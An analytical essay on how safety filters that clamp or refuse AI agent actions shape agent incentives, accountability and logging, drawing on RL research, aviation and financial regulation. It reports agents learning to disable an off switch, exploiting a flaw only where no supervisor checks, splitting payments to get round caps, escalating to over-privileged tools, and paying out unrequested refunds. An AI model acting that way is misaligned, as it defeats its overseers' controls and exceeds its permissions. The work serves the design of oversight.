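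A filter should distinguish an obstacle that the agent can overcome from one that should end the task. If an agent is told that a train ticket is over budget and that it should report any blocked step as a failure, it may stop before it looks for a bus.

### The missing test of silent correction

None of these experiments changes the substance of a call during a live task and then compares agents that know about the change with agents that don't. The live repairs fix the format of calls, MENTOR's corrections need the agent's cooperation, and LeanGuard's search ran only on recordings.

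A flaw in another benchmark, SOP-Bench, suggests what silent correction could hide. Anand and colleagues found that its patient-registration tool ignored its inputs and always returned the correct stored result. Runs were scored only on that result, so wrong inputs affected neither what the agent saw nor its score. In 68% of the runs scored as successful for Qwen3 without a filter, the agent had registered a patient with details that contradicted its own earlier lookups. With MENTOR's suggestions, no successful run contained this error.

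The same thing could happen with LeanGuard's refund edits. Suppose an agent requests a refund to a gift card, and the filter silently sends the money to the customer's original credit card. The refund obeys the policy, but the agent tells the customer to expect a balance on the gift card and may then try to spend that balance. If the filter reports the change, the agent can tell the customer where the money went. A useful trial would need to score what the agent tells the customer as well as where the money goes.

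A test of whether agents notice corrections would also need tasks that produce repairable calls more often. Sankar and colleagues found 88 such calls in 2,780 runs with the filter on, so on similar tasks at most about 3% of runs would contain a correction to notice.

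## Whether agents learn to exploit the limit

An agent that can predict how its filter will respond may choose its requests accordingly. A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows what the agent gains. In the model, the agent's reward is the size of a single payment, and the agent doesn't know the cap, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

If the filter clamps, the agent should ask for 100, since asking for less could only reduce the payment. It then receives the cap, whatever that is, which averages 50.

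If the filter rejects out-of-bounds requests and allows only one try, a request for $x$ goes through with probability $(100-x)/100$, so the average payment is $x(100-x)/100$. The best request is 50, which succeeds half the time and brings in 25 on average.

Now suppose the agent gets a second try but no reason for the refusal. It knows only that the cap is below $x$, so it asks for a smaller amount $y$. The average payment is

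$$\frac{x(100-x)}{100} + \frac{y(x-y)}{100}$$

where the second term covers the caps between $y$ and $x$. The best $y$ is half of $x$, and the best $x$ is two thirds of 100.

| Response | What the agent asks for | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | 100 | 50 |
| Refusal, one try | 50 | 25 |
| Refusal, two tries, no reason | 67, then 33 | 33.3 |
| Refusal, three tries, no reason | 75, then 50, then 25 | 37.5 |
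| Denial that states the cap | 100, then the cap | 50 |

Under clamping, an agent faces no penalty for asking for too much, and its request becomes uninformative. An agent that expects a cap of 30 and one that expects a cap of 90 both ask for 100. This only happens when more is always better for the agent. An agent that needs exactly 70 for a train ticket has no reason to ask for 100 under any of these responses.

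Rejection penalizes requests above the cap, but it also deters requests that the filter would have allowed. With one try, the agent requests 50 even if the cap is 90. Across caps above 50, it requests an average of 25 units less than the filter would have allowed.

A denial that states the cap brings the average back to 50, but it requires one more call and reveals the cap to the agent. The other responses also reveal the cap, though less directly. A clamped payment shows it on the receipt. With unlimited tries and refusals that don't state the cap, an agent can halve the possible range each time and find the cap to within one unit in seven attempts, although every accepted attempt is also a real payment.

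The last row of the table assumes that the agent acts on what it reads. *MetaAct* (2026), which tests rules for language-model agents in simulated worlds, inserted the exact rule into the agent's prompt whenever the agent broke it. In the simulated science tasks, the agent still didn't correct most attempts before the retries ran out.

### What a penalty changes

An intervention penalty penalizes the agent for requesting more than the cap, while the filter still clamps the request. Suppose the agent loses one unit of reward for every unit the filter cuts. Its best request falls from 100 to 50, the same as under one-shot refusal, but the average amount granted is 37.5 instead of 25. The average is higher because when the cap is below 50, the clamping filter still grants the cap, while the refusing filter grants nothing.

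A flat penalty also works in this model. If the agent loses 20 units for a cut of any size, it requests 80, because a smaller request is less likely to exceed the unknown cap. A flat penalty didn't help the vehicle whose proposals were all far above the limit.

Adding the same penalty of 20 to a refusal lowers the best request from 50 to 40, so it deters even more of the legitimate requests. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that training behind a badly designed shield can also make an agent too conservative, because the agent never experiences some situations it could have handled.

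These penalties only affect an agent that learns from its reward. If a filter subtracts 20 from the reward, this doesn't change the behavior of a language model that has fixed parameters and never sees the reward. To discourage such an agent from proposing out-of-bounds actions, a developer has to use another method, such as limiting the number of tries.

### Splitting a payment

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total. If the cap is 40 per payment, an agent can pay a bill of 70 in two payments of 35. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives an example in which three $90 purchases are each under a $100 cap but add up to $270, which exceeds the daily limit of $250. A filter that keeps no running total can't detect this. Whether it clamps or rejects makes no difference, because it lets all three purchases through unchanged.

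A cumulative budget removes the gain from splitting. If 40 units remain, a first payment of 35 leaves 5, so the filter cuts a second payment of 35 to 5 or refuses it. The budget also gives the agent a reason not to over-ask, even under clamping, because an agent that takes all 40 for a phone top-up today can't buy a coach ticket for 35 tomorrow. That reason disappears if the agent has no later purchases to make. If several agents share the budget, the incentive can even reverse, because each does best by claiming the money before the others do.

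If a filter checks two simultaneous requests against the same balance, it can approve more than the total allows. With 40 units left, for example, two requests for 30 would both pass. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, combines a limit per transaction with budgets for periods of time. It checks and reserves the amount in every budget in a single step that no other request can interrupt. When one agent passes work to another, *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for language-model agents, takes the second agent's allowance out of the first's, so the two can't spend the same money twice.

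Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often agents break a shared cap with payments that are individually permitted. Their simulated company has five service roles, including support, billing and retention, which deal with the same customer one after another. Each role can approve payments up to its own limit and look up what the customer has already received. Their combined payments to the customer must not exceed $40.

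The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, at least once with each of the ten models tested. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often. This looks more like neglect of the total than a plan to get around the cap. The customer's contacts arrived already divided among the roles, so no agent had to think of splitting anything. After an automated repair of the company's controls, all 20 further runs with one of the models stayed within the $40 cap.

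### Learning rules that ignore the filter

An agent in training may discover such tactics without planning to, because they earn more reward. Whether it does depends partly on the learning algorithm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies a version of this problem in which a human sometimes overrides the agent. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, the operator has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which gives the robot more reason to stay inside, although the operator never meant to discourage it from going out.

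They also give a numerical example. One course of action earns 1 at every step but leads through a state where the operator may force a move that earns 0. Another earns 0.9 at every step and avoids that state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first is worth 2 without interruptions and the second is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore chooses the second, and the operator can no longer interrupt it.

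Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Some standard algorithms have this property and others don't, and the difference comes down to one term in the update. Many algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ and adjust it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

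Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. For the next action $a'$, Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value in $s'$. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes there, even if a human or a filter imposed it.

Suppose the agent's highest-valued action in the next state is worth 10, but the filter always replaces it with one worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning assigns the step that leads there a future value of 9, as though the filter didn't exist. Sarsa assigns it 1.8, so the agent learns to avoid states where the filter intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a variant called Safe Sarsa, which draws the next action used in the update, $a'$, from the agent's own policy instead of using the imposed action.

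### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this result from interruptions to any mechanism that changes an agent's actions, including clamping, faulty motors and a supervisor who inspects the policy itself. They distinguish two ways an agent can avoid modification. It can steer towards states where the mechanism is less restrictive, or it can adjust its proposals in the current state so that the mechanism doesn't change them.

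Q-learning and the modified Sarsa learn neither. Ordinary Sarsa can learn the first, because its update accounts for what the filter will do at the next step, but not the second. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep changes that raise the total reward, can learn both.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four on two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is on the direct route. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's moves are random, mostly in the wrong direction.

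| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest estimated value | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with its own choice | Drawn from the agent's policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the executed action | Whatever was executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None | Yes | No |

No algorithm both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. An agent that ignores changes to its actions doesn't disable the switch, but for the same reason it doesn't treat the whisky as harmful. Agents that account for those changes avoid the whisky but disable the switch.

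A designer can avoid this trade-off by choosing which action the algorithm records for each kind of change. In these tests, Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa recorded the executed action for the current step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises training the critic on the executed action when a shield is in use. If the algorithm instead records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the random moves as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. The designer can still record executed actions for the off switch, but must know in advance which changes the agent should learn to avoid.

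In another test, the agent chose between a task in simulation and the same task in reality, both with a flaw it could exploit for extra reward. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. Q-learning chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw both times, and was stopped. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies earned the most by exploiting the flaw in reality but not in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning's low reward is arguably the best outcome here, because it shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

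### How far these results reach

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is impossible if a filter blocks every forbidden action. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the operator's interruptions fail some of the time, and make failures rarer as training goes on. Such failures are tolerable when the only result is a wet robot, but a safety filter is meant to prevent them. Under a strict filter, Q-learning may have no experience of the forbidden actions, in which case its values for them stay at their initial settings.

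The proofs also cover only algorithms that keep a separate value for each state and action, so they don't apply to PPO and A2C, the policy gradient methods that trained many of the agents in the filter experiments. Langlois and Everitt ran an early policy gradient method, REINFORCE, on one further problem. It behaved differently from all four other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work.

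An agent that has stopped learning can't adapt to a filter through any of these rules. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, the training process usually counts as an agent and the finished policy doesn't. If the developer later retrains the policy with the filter in place, the incentive to get round the filter returns.

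### Working at the limit

The best allowed action is often at the limit, as it was for the parcel vehicle, and a customer with 40 units left may want to spend all 40. An agent that always ends up at the limit therefore isn't necessarily exploiting it. If an action at the limit is unacceptable, the designer has put the limit in the wrong place.

Even without a safety filter, extreme actions often work well. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) trained agents that could choose only the largest possible action in either direction, such as full force left or full force right. These agents performed competitively across several simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task that penalized large actions, however, an agent that could also choose intermediate forces earned more reward.

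Working at the limit leaves less room for error. If a sensor overestimates the distance to a line by 10 cm, a vehicle that stops at the measured line has crossed the real one, while a vehicle that stops a metre short is still safe. The designer can allow for such errors by adding a margin to the limit.

In exploitation, by contrast, the executed action passes the filter's check but defeats the purpose of the limit, as with the two payments of 35 under a cap of 40. Training can make even a rare error in the check important. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts one action in a thousand, and that action earns the highest reward because it breaks a rule. An agent that picks accepted actions at random will rarely choose it, but one that has learned to maximise reward will choose it every time once it has found it. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent in training learned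 to defeat a learned filter.

The error can also be in ordinary software. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative allowances, so an agent with 100 units that gave another agent −50 would have had 150 left. The next version fixed this. Exact arithmetic in the check doesn't help if the filter accepts an impossible number, and neither clamping nor refusing would have caught the mistake.

### Evidence from trained agents

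There is little direct evidence that agents learn to ask for more than a limit allows because of a filter. In the clearest case, simulated spacecraft studied by Hamilton and colleagues learned to fly too fast and rely on the filter to slow them down. Recent studies show that language-model agents often take more than a task needs, but those agents had no prior training under the limits in question.

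*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the payment model. The researchers work for Skilder, which sells access controls for agents. A user asked for a refund of $1,200, the filter blocked any single refund above $500, and the agent was supposed to pass the request to someone with more authority. In nine of 60 trials, the agent in effect clamped the refund itself by paying out $500, which nobody had asked for.

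The filter's enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because specialist agents also paid out $500 in six of 60 comparison trials that had no software check on the amount. The limit held in every trial with the filter, but a per-call limit would not by itself stop an agent from paying the $1,200 as two refunds of $500 and one of $200.

Agents also over-ask for information and authority. *OverAct* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent that also retrieves card details and past transactions when a user asks for a balance. Over-asking was widespread across seven models and, broadly as predicted, increased as requests became less specific. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose from a library of skills, which are packages of instructions and permissions. The models failed on 36 to 53% of requests, mostly by choosing a broader skill than they needed. In a second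 test, the models were given a skill and chose tools for it, and the failure rate reached 96% when requests were close to the skill's stated limits. But the prompts did not include an instruction to prefer the narrowest option.

A failed call makes this worse. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios in which an agent has three ordinary tools and three with more authority than the task needs. Any of the six can do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent can use the personnel system or write directly to the database and bypass the system's checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. Six of the eleven models turned to a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and each did so in over 30% of scenarios.

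Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test with eight models. When no calls failed, two small Qwen models used a more powerful tool in only 6 to 8% of scenarios. With the temporary errors, they escalated early in 57 and 63%. Parkinson and colleagues then tried labelling each tool with its level of authority, instructing the agent to use the least authority necessary, or both. The results for the largest Qwen model were:

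| Help given to the agent | Escalated before trying every ordinary tool | Finished without a more powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the escalation. In one scenario, the agent tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used the powerful one. When it was also given the instruction, it repeated its first call, which worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it completed only 20% of the scenarios without help, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure.

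These were temporary faults rather than refusals, and the agents had permission to use every tool. A filter's bare refusal could have the same effect if an agent mistakes it for a broken tool. An agent that can't pay 70 through the ordinary payment tool might look for another tool without a cap, so the filter has to apply the same limit to every tool that can move money.

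## Who answers for an action the filter changed

Suppose the filter in the budget example cuts the payment for the train ticket from 70 to 40, and the railway keeps the 40 as a non-refundable deposit. The customer has no ticket and can no longer afford the coach. The agent proposed the correct fare, the customer asked for a ticket, and whoever set the budget at 100 wanted to cap spending, which the filter did. The payment was 40 only because that was what remained of the budget, and nobody considered whether paying 40 towards this ticket was a good idea.

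Four parties might have to answer for an action the filter changed: the agent's developer, the author of the limit, the operator (the company that runs the agent and decides how the filter responds) and anyone who approved the payment. One person can have several of these roles, as when customers set their own budgets. Courts and contracts may divide the cost differently from what seems fair.

The operator bears the most responsibility for this clamp, because the operator decided that the filter should reduce payments to fit the remaining budget without checking whether a smaller payment would be useful. The developer shares the blame if the agent could see that only 40 units remained and asked for 70 anyway, but can fairly reply that the harm came from a payment the agent never proposed. The answer changes if the customer agreed to a smaller amount in advance. A customer who says "top up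 my phone by 70, or less if the budget is short" has accepted a payment of 40 without knowing the exact amount.

If the filter refuses the payment and the customer misses the train, the outcome follows directly from the limit, and whoever set the limit can be asked to defend it. The operator answers for whether the customer found out in time to make other arrangements. If a rejection triggers a fallback action, such as landing a drone, someone chose that action in advance and can explain why.

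If the filter rejects the payment, the agent might buy a coach ticket for 35 instead, and the customer might arrive too late for an interview. The agent chose the coach, so its developer and operator answer for that choice as they would for any other. If the customer approved the coach and the approval request showed the arrival time, some of the responsibility moves to the customer.

The limit itself can also be wrong. Suppose someone typed a budget of 70 instead of 100, so that only 10 units remain. If the filter rejects a larger payment, someone will probably complain and the typing error will be found. If the filter silently reduces the payment to 10, the error may go unnoticed until somebody reads a bank statement.

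### Correcting without telling anyone

There is a good argument for not reporting corrections when they are small and frequent. A filter that checks a drone 20 times a second and adjusts one action in ten makes 7,200 corrections an hour. An operator couldn't read that many messages and would miss the few important ones.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, makes the classic argument on the other side with an example from aviation. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The loss would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was severely damaged.

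In another case, a three-engined airliner was leaking fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further and further to the right. The crew discovered the leak only because the second officer noticed an odd fuel gauge reading and mentioned it to the captain. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

These autopilots were compensating for a fault in the aircraft, whereas a safety filter corrects another controller's commands. The effect on the people in charge is still similar, because a correction that works removes the symptom that would have alerted them. Norman suggests that if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot, the first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

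The control wheel was visibly turned, so the crew technically had the information, but this wasn't enough to alert them. When Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the accident report. A correction that appears only in a log file or in one field of a receipt could be just as easy to miss.

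Adding more alarms would not solve the problem either. Norman criticises cockpits in which every instrument has its own threshold and buzzer, and says that attempts to improve feedback tended to irritate as much as inform. Designers also have little reason to work on the problem, because the equipment works without giving the crew feedback. Norman thought the technology of 1989 could not provide a general solution that would notice any kind of anomaly and raise it naturally. But a monitor for one known kind of compensation was easy to write even then.

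A filter's corrections are of this easier kind, because the filter has both the proposed and the executed action. Suppose an agent charges a battery under a cap of 50 kW, and a failing temperature sensor makes it propose 1 kW more each day, starting from 45 kW. From day 6 on, the battery charges at 50 kW and a chart of executed actions looks normal, but by day 30 the agent is proposing 74 kW. If the operator then fits a bigger cable and raises the cap to 80 kW, the charging rate jumps by almost half. A filter that sends one message when its corrections exceed 5 kW would have alerted the operator on day 12.

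The same monitor would reveal an agent that has learned to ask for too much. With it, the filter doesn't have to report every correction for someone to learn of a trend. The agent may need to know about a correction sooner than the operator does, though, particularly if it is about to tell a customer that it has paid 70.

### Limits that pilots can and can't override

Airliners with electronic flight controls have had filters between the pilot and the control surfaces for decades. Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) lists the limits that its computers enforce in normal operation, including limits on speed, bank angle, pitch and the angle at which the wing meets the air. If a pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers clamp the command to the steepest climb they allow.

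Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, calls Airbus's limits "hard" and Boeing's "soft". As a Boeing 777 approaches a limit, the controls become heavier and warnings sound, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. The pilot can also use a guarded switch to turn off the flight computers responsible for the protection.

The association's pilots compared an Airbus A330 with a Boeing 777 in the manoeuvre for escaping a collision with the ground. The Boeing's soft limits gave no clear advantage. Pilots reached the target climb faster and more consistently in the Airbus, because they could pull the stick all the way back. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits. Rogers describes this as a subjective judgement, based on the possibility that a pilot might need the aircraft's full performance in a situation the designers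 hadn't foreseen.

In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway and skimmed over the water. Its computers blocked reverse thrust until they sensed weight on both main wheels, to keep pilots from using it in the air. The wheels carried too little weight, so reverse thrust stayed blocked and the aircraft overran the runway. The pilots' command was correct, but the filter rejected it because it wrongly estimated that the aircraft was still flying. Rogers comments that a designer who tries to rule out pilot error may only replace it with design error.

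Rogers cites the China Airlines 747 flight to support the view that pilots occasionally need to go up to or even beyond an aircraft's normal structural limits. The flight is therefore evidence for providing an override as well as against silent correction.

Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with flight envelope protection. This is a good reason to have limits, but not to prefer hard ones, since Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among these aircraft. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many other ways, which may explain part of the reduction. SKYbrary's *SE040* contains an industry recommendation that manufacturers protect new designs against excessive banking and low speed, using either hard or soft limits.

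The pilots' argument is partly about responsibility. Under US regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Rogers asks how this can be true if the software can overrule the pilot's commands.

Sometimes the operator sets the limit instead of the manufacturer. At least one airline restricted the engines of its Airbus A319s to 22,000 pounds of thrust, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. Rogers says that operators set such limits to save fuel and make engines last longer, and that lawyers would have a strong case if the missing thrust would have prevented a crash. On the MD-90, by contrast, pilots could push the throttles through a bar and get over 30,000 pounds from engines normally rated at 25,000 or 28,000.

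For an AI agent, the customer or the operator takes the pilot's role, since a filter that the agent could switch off would offer little protection. A customer could exceed the budget through a separate screen that requires a deliberate step, like the bar on the throttle, and would then also be responsible for the overspending.

### Orders that a broker must block

Financial regulators have been more willing to prescribe a response. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers that have direct access to a stock exchange or give their customers access. A broker's controls must be designed to "prevent the entry of orders" that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Under SEC staff guidance, the controls should also reject apparent duplicates and orders outside suitable limits on price or size. The controls can apply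 these limits to single orders or, to help guard against orders split into pieces, over a short period.

Suppose a customer has a threshold of $100,000, has used $60,000, and sends an order to buy $70,000 of shares. The broker's controls should block that order. Buying $40,000 of shares instead would be a different trade, which the customer might not want.

Customers can authorise some variation beforehand. A limit order to buy at $10 or less leaves the exact price to the market, while an all-or-none instruction rules out a partial purchase. A payment agent could ask for similar instructions, such as "all or none" for the train ticket and "up to 70" for the phone top-up.

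The rule also makes the broker responsible for the filter. The SEC's notice in the Federal Register, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A broker therefore can't simply leave the checks to a fast-trading customer and blame the customer later. A legal note on Mondaq reports that the broker Knight Capital agreed in 2013 to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had violated the rule.

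An operator of AI agents could voluntarily accept the same arrangement. The operator would answer for the filter, no matter which company built the agent, and the developer would still answer for what the agent proposed.

### What to write down

None of these parties can show what happened unless somebody recorded it. A log of executed payments would contain only a payment of 40, which looks like an ordinary purchase. The entry below, with invented details, is for a phone top-up that the filter reduced.

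| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 10:42:07 |
| Customer's instruction | "Top up my phone by 70, or less if the budget is short." |
| Proposed action | Pay 70 to the phone company |
| State | Budget 100, spent 60, remaining 40 |
| Rule and version | Monthly budget, version 3, set by the customer on 1 March |
| Response | Clamped |
| Executed action | Paid 40; receipt 8841 |
| Who was told | The agent at 10:42:08; the customer by text message at 10:42:10 |
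| Who approved | Nobody at the time; the instruction allowed a smaller amount |

The difference between the proposed and executed actions is the size of the correction, which the operator needs to detect drift. The state matters because the same proposal would have been fine at the start of the month. The version of the rule matters because the limit can change. If the customer raises the budget to 200 on 15 March, anyone who looks only at the current limit won't understand why the filter cut an action on the 14th.

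Someone should also be able to find out why the limit is set where it is. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommends keeping documents that justify the continued use of each control and its settings, and testing whether those settings would stop a bad order in different scenarios, such as a large order for a rarely traded share. For the phone top-up, a note that the customer chose the budget is enough. For the A319's thrust limit, the recorded reason would show whether the airline was protecting passengers or engines.

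When a person approves an action, the record should include what was on the screen as well as the person's name and the time. Volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt spelled out the consequences. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that organisations need evidence of whether the person could really have intervened in that situation. Approval would be poor evidence of consent if the request expired after five seconds or offered no way to refuse.

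For fast machines, recording every step in this detail may take too much storage. The filter can instead log only the steps at which it changed an action, along with regular totals for the rest. The log should still show when the filter was switched off or had failed, because otherwise those periods would look as if no action had needed correcting.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on records and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. An agent that tops up phones probably isn't high-risk.

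The record-keeping rule in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system once it is in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require logs to include both the proposed and the executed action. But repeated corrections by a filter could well be a sign of risk, so a log without them might not serve the article's purpose.

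The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rules on oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
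- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Neither article requires clamping, refusing or handing back in particular, so a filter could use any of the three, provided that the overseers keep these abilities. The requirement to detect anomalies counts against a filter that hides its corrections from everyone, although the article doesn't forbid silent corrections as such. The last requirement is closer to a fallback action, because the system has to end up in a safe state and not just switch off. The article also doesn't require a person to approve each action for most high-risk systems. Remote biometric identification is the only case in which two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and that rule has exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

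These rules don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The preamble to the official version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected.

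The amendment also limits which systems the rules cover. Systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Machinery has moved to a group of products to which Articles 12 and 14 don't apply directly. Factory robot arms, one of the most natural uses for a clamping filter, will therefore fall mainly under the EU's separate machinery rules.

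### When the approver takes the blame

Adding a human approver may place responsibility on that person unfairly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the technology's reputation.

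One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual stall protection. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

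News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Two of the three pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, so they had little practice flying without the protection. Simulated agents that trained with a filter had the same trouble when researchers removed it.

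The closest case to an approval prompt is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015. The car would choose when to change lanes, but the driver would have to confirm each change with the turn signal. That brief action could make the driver responsible for a manoeuvre the software planned. A customer who taps "approve" on a payment is in a similar position, especially after dozens of harmless requests. In a later essay, Norman says that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it learn to expect it to work.

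One reply is that people near the machine don't always get the blame. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A software error made the machine report that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and investigators had already established the cause, after months of work, when the accidents became public. Good evidence can therefore protect an operator, which is a reason to keep detailed records.

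But a record can also make the problem worse. An entry that contains only "approved by the customer, 10:42" makes the customer look responsible. A fairer entry would also show that the request was worded "Pay 40 to the railway?", with no warning that 40 wouldn't buy the ticket.

Elish's argument still allows for approvers to be responsible when they have the relevant facts, enough time and the power to refuse. A customer who reads "40 will not buy this ticket, and the railway won't refund it" and still approves the payment has made a real decision. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that oversight depends on a person with sufficient "AI literacy, training and authority". If the operator can't provide these conditions, it should remove or redesign the approval step and answer for the outcome itself.
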